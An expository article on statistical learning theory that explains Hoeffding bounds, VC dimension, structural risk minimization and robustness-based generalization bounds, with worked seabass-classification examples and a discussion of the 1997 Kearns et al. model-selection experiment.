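# Structural risk minimization and robustness-based generalization bounds for classifiers

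## Training error, true risk and two ways to bound the gap

Structural risk minimization and robustness-based generalization bounds belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. A learning algorithm builds a classifier from examples whose categories are known, and the classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on those examples than on new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits this difference. Structural risk minimization, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, bounds the difference using the richness of the set of classifiers that the algorithm searches, and penalizes richness during training. Robustness-based bounds, which date from the late 2000s, use the distance between new examples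 and old ones and have no term that measures the set of classifiers.

### A binary classification problem

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) adapts an example from an older textbook. Conservationists want to count the European seabass that pass through a narrow strait, so they install an underwater camera that photographs anything that moves. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so each picture is a point in a square. Someone labels a sample of pictures by hand as seabass or not, and a learning algorithm uses the sample to draw a boundary through the square with "seabass" on one side. This is binary classification because there are two possible labels.

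Write $D$ for the unknown distribution that produces pictures together with their labels. The true risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it errs on a new picture,

$$L(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[h(X) \neq Y],$$

and its training error $\hat L(h)$ is the share of the labelled examples that it gets wrong. If a line misplaces 10 of 200 training pictures, its training error is 5%. Both quantities are averages of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Anyone can compute the training error. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing $D$.

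Even the best classifier may have a true risk above zero, because the features may not determine the label. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of predicting a person's gender from height when 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men. Any classifier then errs on at least 40% of people of that height.

The standard theory assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from $D$ (an i.i.d. sample) and that new examples come from the same $D$. The camera would break these assumptions if ten consecutive pictures showed the same fish, or if the water turned muddy after the labelling. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example where they clearly fail, because chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. A bound that relies on these assumptions is no longer valid in such cases.

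A classifier with low training error can still have high true risk if it overfits, meaning that it fits the training data in a way that doesn't carry over to new inputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme example in which inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upward. Their classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any input it has seen, and answers +1 for every other input. Its training error is 0. But a new input almost never matches a stored one, so the classifier is wrong on nearly every input below 0.5 and its true risk is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

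### Hoeffding's inequality, and where it stops

For a classifier that someone fixed before looking at the data, the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. The training error is an average of $n$ independent numbers, each with expected value $L(h)$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average strays:

$$P\big(|\hat L(h) - L(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

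The proof is short. Let $U_i$ be the true risk minus the loss on example $i$, so that $U_i$ has mean zero and a range of length 1. For any $\lambda > 0$, the event that the $U_i$ sum to at least $n\varepsilon$ is the event that $e^{\lambda \sum U_i}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) turns this into

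$$P\Big(\sum U_i \ge n\varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n} E\big[e^{\lambda U_i}\big] \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The product appears because the examples are independent, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

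Usually only one direction matters, the one where the training error is too flattering. Solving for $\varepsilon$, one finds that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A statement of this kind is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. With 200 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.087, so a line with a training error of 5% has a true risk below 14% at 95% confidence, provided someone chose the line before seeing the pictures. With 20,000 pictures, the square root falls below 0.01.

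A learning algorithm picks $h$ after looking at the whole sample. The loss on each example then depends on all the others through $h$, so the losses are no longer independent and the expectation in the proof no longer splits into a product. The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that treating the learned classifier as fixed in the inequality also fixes the dataset, which leaves nothing random for the probability to refer to. Every classifier has a small set of misleading samples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each such set, but not the probability that an algorithm returns a classifier for which the training sample is misleading.

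When an algorithm chooses among many rules, the one it picks can have a training error far below its true risk. Suppose 1,000 rules label pictures by independent coin tosses, and all are tested on the same ten pictures. Each rule has a 1/1024 chance of labelling all ten correctly, and the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. When that happens, an algorithm that keeps the best performer picks a rule with zero training error and a true risk of 1/2.

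Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows that choosing among $M$ rules listed beforehand changes $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound to $\ln(M/\delta)$. For 1,000 rules and 200 pictures, this raises the margin from 8.7 to 15.7 percentage points, which is tolerable. The margin becomes too large in Seldin's next example, where the list grows with the data. An algorithm predicts from student numbers whether each student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample contains $n$ of them, and the algorithm may choose any of the $2^{2n}$ possible assignments. Some assignment always fits the sample perfectly, but the algorithm can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total. Its true risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average for every $n$, and the margin in the bound is always at least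 0.83.

One remedy is to keep some labelled pictures out of training and use them as a test set. The classifier doesn't depend on these pictures, so, as Sterkenburg notes, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. But this leaves less data for training, and the test set must not be used to choose the classifier. If a team tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, the inequality no longer applies directly to the chosen classifier, because it was selected from fifty using the same data.

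### Hypothesis classes and the VC dimension

The set of classifiers from which a learning method chooses is its hypothesis class. The straight lines through the seabass square form one such class, and the quadratic curves form a larger one. Both are infinite, so a bound based on the number of classifiers in the class doesn't help. Theorists instead look for uniform convergence, which means that for a large enough sample, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training error of every classifier in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its true risk. The guarantee then holds for whichever classifier the algorithm returns, however it was chosen. It must also hold for classifiers that no sensible algorithm would return, which is one reason critics of the approach find its bounds pessimistic.

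Whether a class has the property depends on how flexibly it can label points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. For any three points that do not lie on one line, a line can separate the two labels in each of the eight possible labellings. Three points in a row fail because no line separates the middle one from the other two, but the definition requires only one set of three that works. No set of four points works. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the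 other because the diagonals cross. For hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension is $d+1$.

The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg recalls Vapnik's example of the sine functions $\sin(\alpha x)$, a class with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of classifiers has uniform convergence for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The bound on the gap between training error and true risk grows with the VC dimension and shrinks with the sample size. Structural risk minimization uses this result to choose, from a nested sequence of classes, the classifier with the smallest sum of training error and complexity penalty. Since the VC dimension depends only on the class, the resulting bounds hold for every distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf see this as both an advantage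 and a disadvantage. The disadvantage is that such measures ignore any favourable properties of the data at hand and "often lead to rather loose bounds".

### Hinge loss, norm and regularization

Much of the dispute between the two approaches concerns the support vector machine (SVM), a method for fitting linear boundaries. Let the labels be $y = +1$ for seabass and $y = -1$ otherwise, and give each picture $x$ a score $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, one per feature, and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score is the predicted label. The SVM uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, to measure fit. A seabass with score 2 has a loss of 0. One with score 0.4 is classified correctly but still has a loss of 0.6, and one with score −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. The hinge loss is never negative and is at least 1 for every mistake, so it is never below the 0-1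 loss, and an upper bound on the hinge loss is also an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

The norm $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. For $w = (3, 4)$ it is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. It sets the steepness of the score, so moving a picture a distance $r$ in the square changes its score by at most $r\|w\|$. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ makes the score twice as steep without moving the boundary.

Regularization means adding a penalty to the training error so that the algorithm does not chase the data too closely. In the version of the SVM that matters most for what follows, the algorithm minimizes

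$$c\,\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

where the regularization strength $c$ sets the weight of the penalty against the training loss. A large $c$ produces a flat score that tolerates some misplaced pictures, and a small $c$ lets the score grow steep in order to fit them. That the penalty tends to help on new data is common ground. The usual explanation is that a limit on the norm shrinks the hypothesis class.

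### Robustness, and three other things that go by the name

The other explanation uses distances between examples. If each new example lies near a training example with the same label, and the loss changes little between the two, then the average loss on the new examples must be close to the average loss on the old ones. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call an algorithm robust when the loss of its solutions changes little between training examples and nearby new examples with the same label. The norm of $w$ can limit this change. When $\|w\| = 5$, the hinge loss on a new seabass picture at distance 0.02 from a training picture of a seabass is at most $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$ higher. The argument uses only one classifier and pairs of nearby points, without considering the other classifiers that the algorithm might have returned.

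The idea of robustness comes from robust optimization, in which a decision maker picks the option that does best under the worst disturbance in some allowed set. The word has a different meaning in robust statistics, which studies how an estimate responds to a small change in the assumed statistical model, for example when a tiny fraction of the data comes from a different distribution.

Algorithmic stability is more closely related to robustness. An algorithm is stable if deleting one training example barely changes the classifier it returns. Stability compares two classifiers trained on almost the same data, whereas robustness in Xu and Mannor's sense compares the losses of a single classifier at two nearby points. Like robustness, stability gives generalization bounds that do not require measuring the complexity of the hypothesis class.

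Robustness can also mean accuracy under attack, where an opponent alters the inputs on purpose, as spammers do when they reword messages to get past a filter. The classifier must then do well on the altered inputs themselves. In a generalization bound, the displacement describes how one ordinary sample differs from another, and there need not be an opponent. The senses of robustness are easy to confuse in the case of the SVM, because it is stable and also passes a standard test from robust statistics.

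### Two claims from 2008

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, applied robust optimization to the SVM. They proved that, when no line separates the training data perfectly, the norm penalty above is equivalent to training against the worst displacement of the data within a fixed total budget. In their introduction, they contrast this view of regularization with the usual one. They treat the test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample, and report that if the size of the total perturbation, or a limit on it, is known, the norm penalty also limits how much worse the SVM can do on the test sample than on the training sample.

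Xu and colleagues write that the perturbation bound, unlike a standard PAC bound, depends neither on how rich the class of candidate classifiers is nor on i.i.d. sampling. This is easy to believe of the inequality itself, which compares losses on two finite sets of points and contains no probabilities. But the bound yields a number only if someone knows how far the new pictures lie from the old ones, and the claim doesn't include a way to find out. If the only way to learn the size of the perturbation is to assume i.i.d. sampling and measure how thinly the sample covers the space, then using the bound requires the sampling assumption after all, and perhaps a different kind of complexity term.

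The other claim is a criticism of structural risk minimization, which sets the regularization strength by minimizing a bound made up of training error and a complexity term. Xu and colleagues argue that the complexity term typically puts too much weight on the regularizer, and that the approach is often too pessimistic "for problems with more structure", though they do not define "structure" there. In support they cite a 1997 comparison of model selection methods by Michael Kearns and colleagues. This claim is logically separate from the first, because whether a bound contains a complexity term does not determine whether it leads to a good choice of regularization strength.

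The following sections test both claims on learning problems, starting with the seabass square and the question of how curved a boundary the data can support.

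## Choosing a polynomial boundary by structural risk minimization

Suppose most seabass in the camera's pictures are of medium size and medium brightness. They then fill a patch in the middle of the unit square, which an ellipse can enclose but a line cannot. An ellipse is a polynomial boundary of degree 2, the set of points where some polynomial of degree at most 2 in size $s$ and brightness $b$ equals zero. Lines have degree 1, and higher degrees allow more bends. The class of boundaries for each degree contains the classes for all lower degrees. For example, a line is a quadratic boundary whose quadratic coefficients are zero. The lowest training error therefore never rises with the degree, so minimizing training error alone gives no reason to choose a low degree. Structural risk minimization (SRM) adds a penalty that increases with the degree.

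The charge depends on the VC dimension, which is easy to find here. A quadratic boundary has the equation

$$a_0 + a_1 s + a_2 b + a_3 s^2 + a_4 sb + a_5 b^2 = 0.$$

If software replaces each picture $(s, b)$ with the five numbers $(s, b, s^2, sb, b^2)$, this equation describes a hyperplane in five dimensions, and hyperplanes in five dimensions have VC dimension 6. The new points all lie on a curved surface, but the VC dimension is still 6 because the VC dimension of such a class equals its number of independent coefficients. Let $n$ be the degree and $m$ the number of training pictures. A polynomial of degree $n$ in two variables has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients, so the VC dimension is 3 for lines, 6 for quadratics, 10 for cubics and 15 for quartics. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) uses the same expansion for any number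 of features. With 100 features instead of two, the cubic class has a VC dimension of 176,851.

### The fundamental theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, state the fundamental theorem of statistical learning as a list of equivalent conditions. The theorem extends a 1971 result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It states that, for binary classification with the 0-1 loss, a class has a finite VC dimension exactly when some algorithm can learn it. An algorithm learns a class if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a classifier whose true risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class, using a sample size that works for every distribution. If any algorithm can do this, so can empirical risk minimization, which returns the classifier with the lowest training error.

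The theorem also has a quantitative form. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the sample size that uniform convergence requires is proportional to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, up to constants. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the uniform bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

$$|L(h) - \hat L(h)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The constant $C$ is the same for all classes and all distributions. The theorem does not give its value.

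The proof first counts labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ points in at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ ways. Lines can therefore label 1,000 pictures in at most about 167 million of the $2^{1000}$ possible ways, so the infinite class behaves like a finite list on any given sample. The true risk still depends on every picture the camera might take. To remove this dependence, the proof compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only $2m$ points then matter, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each labelling of them in turn.

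The textbook's simplest version of this argument has explicit constants. For lines and 1,000 pictures, the largest gap between training error and true risk in the class is at most 0.19 on average over samples. Markov's inequality turns this average into a 95% guarantee by dividing it by $\delta = 0.05$, which gives a vacuous bound of 3.84. A longer proof replaces the division by $\delta$ with the much milder $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula above.

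### Splitting the failure probability among the degrees

The class of all polynomial boundaries has infinite VC dimension, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. SRM gets around this by treating each degree separately. Before seeing the data, someone gives each degree $n$ a weight $w(n)$ such that the weights add up to at most 1, for example $w(n) = 2^{-n}$. The uniform bound then applies to degree $n$ with failure probability $w(n)\delta$ in place of $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for lines may fail with probability 0.025, the bound for quadratics with probability 0.0125, and so on. The probability that at least one of the bounds fails is at most the sum of these numbers, and the sum is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every degree $n$ and every $h$ in the class $H_n$ of that degree,

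$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) - \ln w(n) - \ln\delta}{m}}.$$

The SRM rule returns the classifier that minimizes the right-hand side of the bound. A classifier that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their penalties, so a line gets the penalty for the class of lines.

The weights add little to the penalty in this problem. At degree 10, where the VC dimension is 66, the term $-\ln w(n)$ is 6.9 with $w(n) = 2^{-n}$ and 5.1 with another common choice, $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. For a sequence in which class $n$ has VC dimension $n$, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the extra sample SRM needs because the right class is not known in advance grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But nobody can know the required sample size beforehand, because it depends on where in the sequence the best classifier lies.

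Suppose there are 1,000 labelled pictures, $\delta = 0.05$, and the best boundaries of degrees 1 to 4 have training errors of 0.20, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.105. For lines, the quantity under the root is $(3 + 0.69 + 3.00)/1000$, so the penalty is 0.082 when $C = 1$. The penalties for the other degrees are calculated in the same way.

| Degree | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty, C = 1 | Bound, C = 1 | Bound, C = 5 |
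|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.282 | **0.609** |
| 2 | 6 | 0.120 | 0.102 | **0.222** | 0.629 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.233 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.105 | 0.144 | 0.249 | 0.826 |

With $C = 1$ the rule picks a quadratic boundary, and with $C = 5$ it picks a line. The data are the same in both columns, so the switch comes entirely from the constant, and it happens at a value of $C$ just under 4. At $C = 5$ the penalty on cubics is 0.614, so the rule would pick a line that misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 pictures over a cubic that classifies them all correctly. If the training errors stayed the same, the rule with $C = 5$ would need about 1,580 pictures to pick the quadratic.

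If the inequality holds with $C = 1$, it also holds with $C = 5$, because the right-hand side only gets larger. The looser bound is less informative about the true risk, and using it to choose a classifier regularizes more heavily. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, describe SRM as the best trade-off between approximation error and a distribution-free upper bound on the estimation error, and warn that such bounds may be too conservative for specific distributions. The constants in published bounds have varied by far more than a factor of 5. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) reports constants of 9 or 18 for a type of bound in which earlier constants were 1,000 or unstated.

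### From the degree to the norm of the weight vector

SRM can also set the strength of the norm penalty in a support vector machine (SVM), which plays the role that degree plays in the polynomial example. The nested classes are balls of weight vectors, first those with $\|w\| \le 2$, then those with $\|w\| \le 4$, and so on. They all have the same VC dimension, because shrinking $w$ doesn't move the boundary, so every ball contains every boundary. But a small norm limits how steep the score can be, and therefore how low the hinge loss can go.

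A measure called Rademacher complexity captures the difference. Toss a coin for each training picture to give it a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and ask how well the best score in the class can match the signs. For scores $\langle w, x\rangle$ with $\|w\| \le B$ (leaving out the constant $b$ for simplicity), the best average match is

$$\frac{B}{m}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i x_i\Big\|.$$

The sum is a random walk of $m$ steps. If no input vector is longer than $R$, the walk ends at an average distance of at most $R\sqrt m$ from its start, so the complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt m$. The number of features doesn't appear in this bound. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari derive sharp bounds of this kind for several norms in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*.

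To get from here to the error rate, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. It is never below the 0-1 loss and never above the hinge loss. For one ball of radius $B$, their theorem then implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the ball has an error rate of at most

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max(0, 1 - y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle) + \frac{2BR}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

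Nobody knows the right radius in advance, so the proof splits $\delta$ again. The ball of radius $2^i$ receives the share $\delta/(2i^2)$. Any $w$ with norm above 1 lies in some ball of radius at most $2\|w\|$, which turns the middle term into $4R\|w\|/\sqrt m$. The last term now depends on $\|w\|$, but so weakly that one can ignore it when minimizing. Multiplying the rest by $m$ leaves

$$4R\sqrt m\,\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^m \max(0, 1 - y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle),$$

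which is the SVM objective with regularization strength $c = 4R\sqrt m$. In the seabass square $R = \sqrt2$, and 1,000 pictures give $c \approx 179$. In the perturbation view of Xu and colleagues, $c$ is instead the displacement budget.

The factor of 4 is partly an artifact of the proof, since a factor of 2 comes from doubling the radius at each step. If the radii grew by 10% at a time, the same argument would give $2.2R\sqrt m$, or $c \approx 98$. For a weight vector of norm 5, the finer grid would add only 0.03 to the last term of the bound. The regularization strength would fall by almost half with no change in the seabass data.

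With 16 examples or fewer, the minimum is at $w = 0$ whatever the labels are. The zero weight vector has a hinge loss of 1 on every example. Raising the norm by one unit lowers the average loss by at most $R$ but adds $4R/\sqrt m$ to the penalty, an increase of at least $R$ when $m \le 16$.

### Penalties and classes that depend on the data

$R$ is the length of the longest possible input, and the VC dimension depends on the least favourable arrangement of points, so a penalty computed from the actual sample can be smaller. In the random-walk argument, one can replace $R$ by the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. For pictures spread evenly over the unit square, this length is 0.82 instead of 1.41, which reduces the weight on the norm by 42%. But the last term of the single-ball bound rises from 0.09 to 0.37 at 1,000 pictures. Because that term is the same for every $w$ in the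 ball, the bound may get worse even though the regularization gets lighter. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* proposes penalties of this random-sign type and shows that the usual VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on them.

The classical theorem also requires the sequence of classes to be fixed before the data are seen. This rules out an attractive ordering for SVMs, by margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points), because the margin depends on the data. In *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) generalized Vapnik's method to sequences that depend on the sample. In *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002) then made the capacity term in margin bounds depend on the sample as well. They used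 the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension that measures how many points a class can label in every possible way by a required margin. For one class of functions with bounded slope, they drew 1,000 points uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The measured dimension was about 20% below the worst case when the required margin was small, and the difference grew as the points became more concentrated.

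PAC-Bayes bounds offer another way to choose the regularization strength. They apply to a classifier drawn at random from a set. One fixes a prior distribution over the set before seeing the data and picks a posterior distribution afterward. The bound grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. Sahu and Hemachandra (2019), in *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers*, applied this to SVMs trained with a finite list of regularization strengths. They looked for the posterior that minimizes the bound under five ways of measuring the gap between average training error and average true risk. With the plain difference and a uniform prior, the solution has a closed form in which each classifier's probability is proportional to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is its number of mistakes. If three settings make 100, 101 and 105 mistakes, they receive probabilities of about 73%, 27% and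 0.5%. The guarantee holds only if the mistakes are counted on pictures not used to train the classifiers.

Sahu and Hemachandra tested the method on nine public datasets. On most of them, all five versions reached test errors among the lowest 10%. The exceptions were Bupa and two datasets whose classes a hyperplane separates almost perfectly. The version with the tightest bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and took a lot of computation.

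### Do the guarantees justify a preference for simplicity?

Sterkenburg asks whether results like these justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, in the form of a norm to trade fit for simplicity. His argument uses two guarantees. One is the SRM bound itself, which he calls "what you see is what you get": the training error of the selected classifier, plus its penalty, limits its true risk. The other, which he calls reliability, compares the selected classifier $\hat h$ with every alternative. The bound for $\hat h$ is no larger than the bound for any other $h$, and the training error of $h$ exceeds its true risk by at most its own penalty. Therefore

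$$L(\hat h) \le L(h) + 2\,\mathrm{penalty}(h)$$

for every $h$ in every class. In the example with $C = 1$, the selected boundary is at most 0.20 worse than the best quadratic and at most 0.29 worse than the best quartic.

The argument assumes that, with a complex hypothesis class, these two guarantees require trading fit for simplicity, and that one should aim for them. If both assumptions hold, one should trade fit for simplicity.

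Sterkenburg admits that the first premise is not quite a theorem, but he proves that empirical risk minimization fails to give the reliability guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension. His proof places the data on $2m$ points that the class can shatter. Each label agrees with a reference classifier two-thirds of the time, and the rest is noise. Many points appear only once in the sample, so minimizing training error means copying their noise. With probability above 1/45, the selected classifier is at least 1/48 worse than the reference, however large the sample.

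This rules out one alternative to SRM but not others. Sterkenburg names cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, as a possible exception, and says its theory is less well understood. Using a single held-out set is a stronger alternative than he allows. If a team fits the four boundaries to 800 pictures and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the other 200, Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for four candidates gives a margin of 0.105 at 95% confidence. The SRM margin for quadratics is 0.102 if $C = 1$ and 0.51 if $C = 5$. The held-out method has no explicit preference for simplicity, although using it to choose among classes of different degree may have much the same effect.

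The second premise raises a worry about circularity. Both guarantees depend on a chosen sequence of classes and weights, and an odd choice can reverse the order of preference. If a class contains only one particular wiggly quartic curve and has weight 1/2, its VC dimension is 0 and its penalty is 0.061, less than the 0.082 for lines. The guarantee still holds as long as the classes and weights were chosen before the data were seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude from cases like this that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The philosopher John Norton argues that talk of simplicity merely stands in for background facts about the domain. On this view, preferring lines helps if real boundaries happen to be nearly straight and hurts otherwise, and any justification of that preference would have to assume what it sets out to show.

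Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, construct a sequence of classes in which, for every sample size, some distribution leaves SRM with a true risk of 1/2, as bad as guessing. The weights alone can cause this, even when the penalty uses a VC dimension suited to the actual distribution. They must add up to at most 1, so some class far along the sequence has a tiny weight, and its penalty outweighs any improvement in fit. The paper also gives a learner that succeeds on these distributions. It trains on small subsets of the sample, tests each result on the remaining examples, and sets the penalty by the size of the subset.

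Sterkenburg answers the circularity worry by treating regularization as a strategy that can be sensible without any belief that the world is simple. Part of his reply is that SRM can lower the error term by more than it can raise it. With 1,000 pictures and $C = 1$, empirical risk minimization on quadratics alone has an error term of 0.095. SRM on two equally weighted classes, lines and quadratics, has an error term of 0.082 if a line turns out to be best and 0.098 if not. Sterkenburg uses VC dimensions of 4 and 5 in this example and finds the difference unimpressive, but the correct values, 3 and 6, used here, support his argument better. With 100 nested classes whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, SRM has a smaller error term than empirical risk minimization on the largest class if the best classifier is in one of the first 95 classes, and one only 2% larger if it is in the last.

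In the unlucky case, that helps little if the bound for the whole class was already useless. He then turns to the other guarantee, that the user always learns whether the sequence was a good choice. If SRM selects from an early class, the penalty is small and the training error is a good estimate of the true risk, so the user has reason to go ahead if it is low and to start again with different classes if it is high. If SRM selects from a late class despite the penalty, this suggests that the ordering was a poor match for the problem.

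The reply is convincing only when the bounds are tight. With $C = 5$, SRM selects a line with a training error of 0.20 and guarantees only that its true risk is below 0.61. That bound is too loose to tell the user whether to use the line or start again. In the table, starting again with quadratics would have been right if the smaller constant was the realistic one. Sterkenburg's premises support trading some fit for simplicity, but they don't determine the rate. The 1997 experiment by Kearns and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite against SRM, measured the effect of that rate on a problem simple enough to compute the true risk.

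## The intervals experiment: when a complexity penalty is too heavy

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) compares three ways of choosing how many changes of label a classifier may have. The inputs are single numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates across 100 segments of equal width, so it is 0 below 0.01, 1 from there to 0.02, and so on. Kearns and colleagues flipped each training label with probability 0.2, the noise rate. The class $F_d$ contains every function on the interval with at most $d$ changes of label, so $d$ measures complexity here, as degree did in the seabass square. The VC dimension of $F_d$ is $d+1$, which the paper rounds to $d$.

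For most classes, nobody knows an efficient way to find the function with the lowest training error, so a poor experimental result may come from the search rather than the penalty. For intervals, a fast exact method exists. It starts from a function that fits every training label and removes two label changes at a time, usually by merging the run of examples that adds the fewest mistakes into its neighbours. Because the experimenters chose the target, they could also compute the exact probability that each function disagrees with it, called the noise-free error $e$. The true risk, measured on noisy labels, is $0.2 + 0.6e$. It is 0.2 for the target itself and 0.5 for a constant classifier, which gets half of the segments wrong.

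With 2,000 examples, a segment holds about 20, and about four of them have the wrong label. Two neighbouring examples in the same segment have different labels when noise has flipped exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A function that fits all 2,000 labels therefore changes value about 676 times, while the target changes 99 times.

### Two versions of Vapnik's rule

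Guaranteed risk minimization (GRM) is SRM with a specific penalty that Vapnik derived from the VC dimension. If $\hat L_d$ is the lowest training error in $F_d$, GRM picks the $d$ that minimizes

$$\hat L_d + A_d\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{\hat L_d}{A_d}}\right), \qquad A_d = \frac{d}{m}\left(\ln\frac{2m}{d} + 1\right).$$

Kearns and colleagues used a lighter version, with the same formula but $A_d = d/m$. In both versions, the penalty is $2A_d$ when the training error is zero and grows with the training error.

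The logarithm protects against the case where many functions in a class share the lowest training error and the learning algorithm returns the worst of them. Kearns and colleagues dropped it because it made GRM "uncompetitive" in their experiments, and they published no curves for the original rule. To see how large the logarithm's effect is, suppose there are 2,000 examples and the best function with 100 changes has a training error of 0.18, a little below the noise rate because it fits some of the noise.

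| Changes of label | Training error | Score without the logarithm | Score with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| 100 | 0.18 | **0.34** | 0.73 |
| 676 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.88 |

Without the logarithm, $A_{100} = 0.05$ and the penalty is $0.05 \times (1 + \sqrt{4.6}) = 0.157$. With the logarithm, $A_{100} = 0.234$ and the penalty is 0.546. The original rule therefore returns a constant classifier, which is no better than guessing, although the sample contains 20 examples for every segment. If the training error were 0.19, the rule would start to prefer 100 changes at about 4,700 examples.

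The lighter rule no longer has the guarantee. The uniform bound of the fundamental theorem also has no logarithm, but it contains an unspecified constant $C$, so removing the logarithm and keeping the rest of the formula amounts to guessing $C$.

### Which complexity each method chose

The second method, minimum description length (MDL), comes from information theory and treats a classifier as a way to compress the labels. Someone who has the inputs could reconstruct the labels from a list of the places where the function changes and a list of its mistakes. These lists take $H(d/m)$ and $H(\hat L_d)$ bits per example, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy. MDL picks the $d$ with the smallest total. The remaining method, hold-out cross-validation, trains on 90% of the examples and picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the other 10%.

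MDL had the lowest noise-free error up to about 1,000 examples, and GRM had the lowest from there to about 2,500. Beyond that, MDL, GRM and hold-out were close, with hold-out slightly worse. Hold-out was never the best, but it stayed near the better of the other two and clearly beat each of them at the sample sizes where that method was weakest.

The chosen complexities explain the pattern. GRM's choice was too low at first and rose slowly, reaching 100 changes at about 1,500 examples. In a single run with 500 examples, its score was lowest at roughly 40 changes. MDL fitted every label, including the flipped ones, until its choice dropped abruptly to 100. Hold-out reached 100 sooner than GRM, but it overshot and its choice kept varying somewhat.

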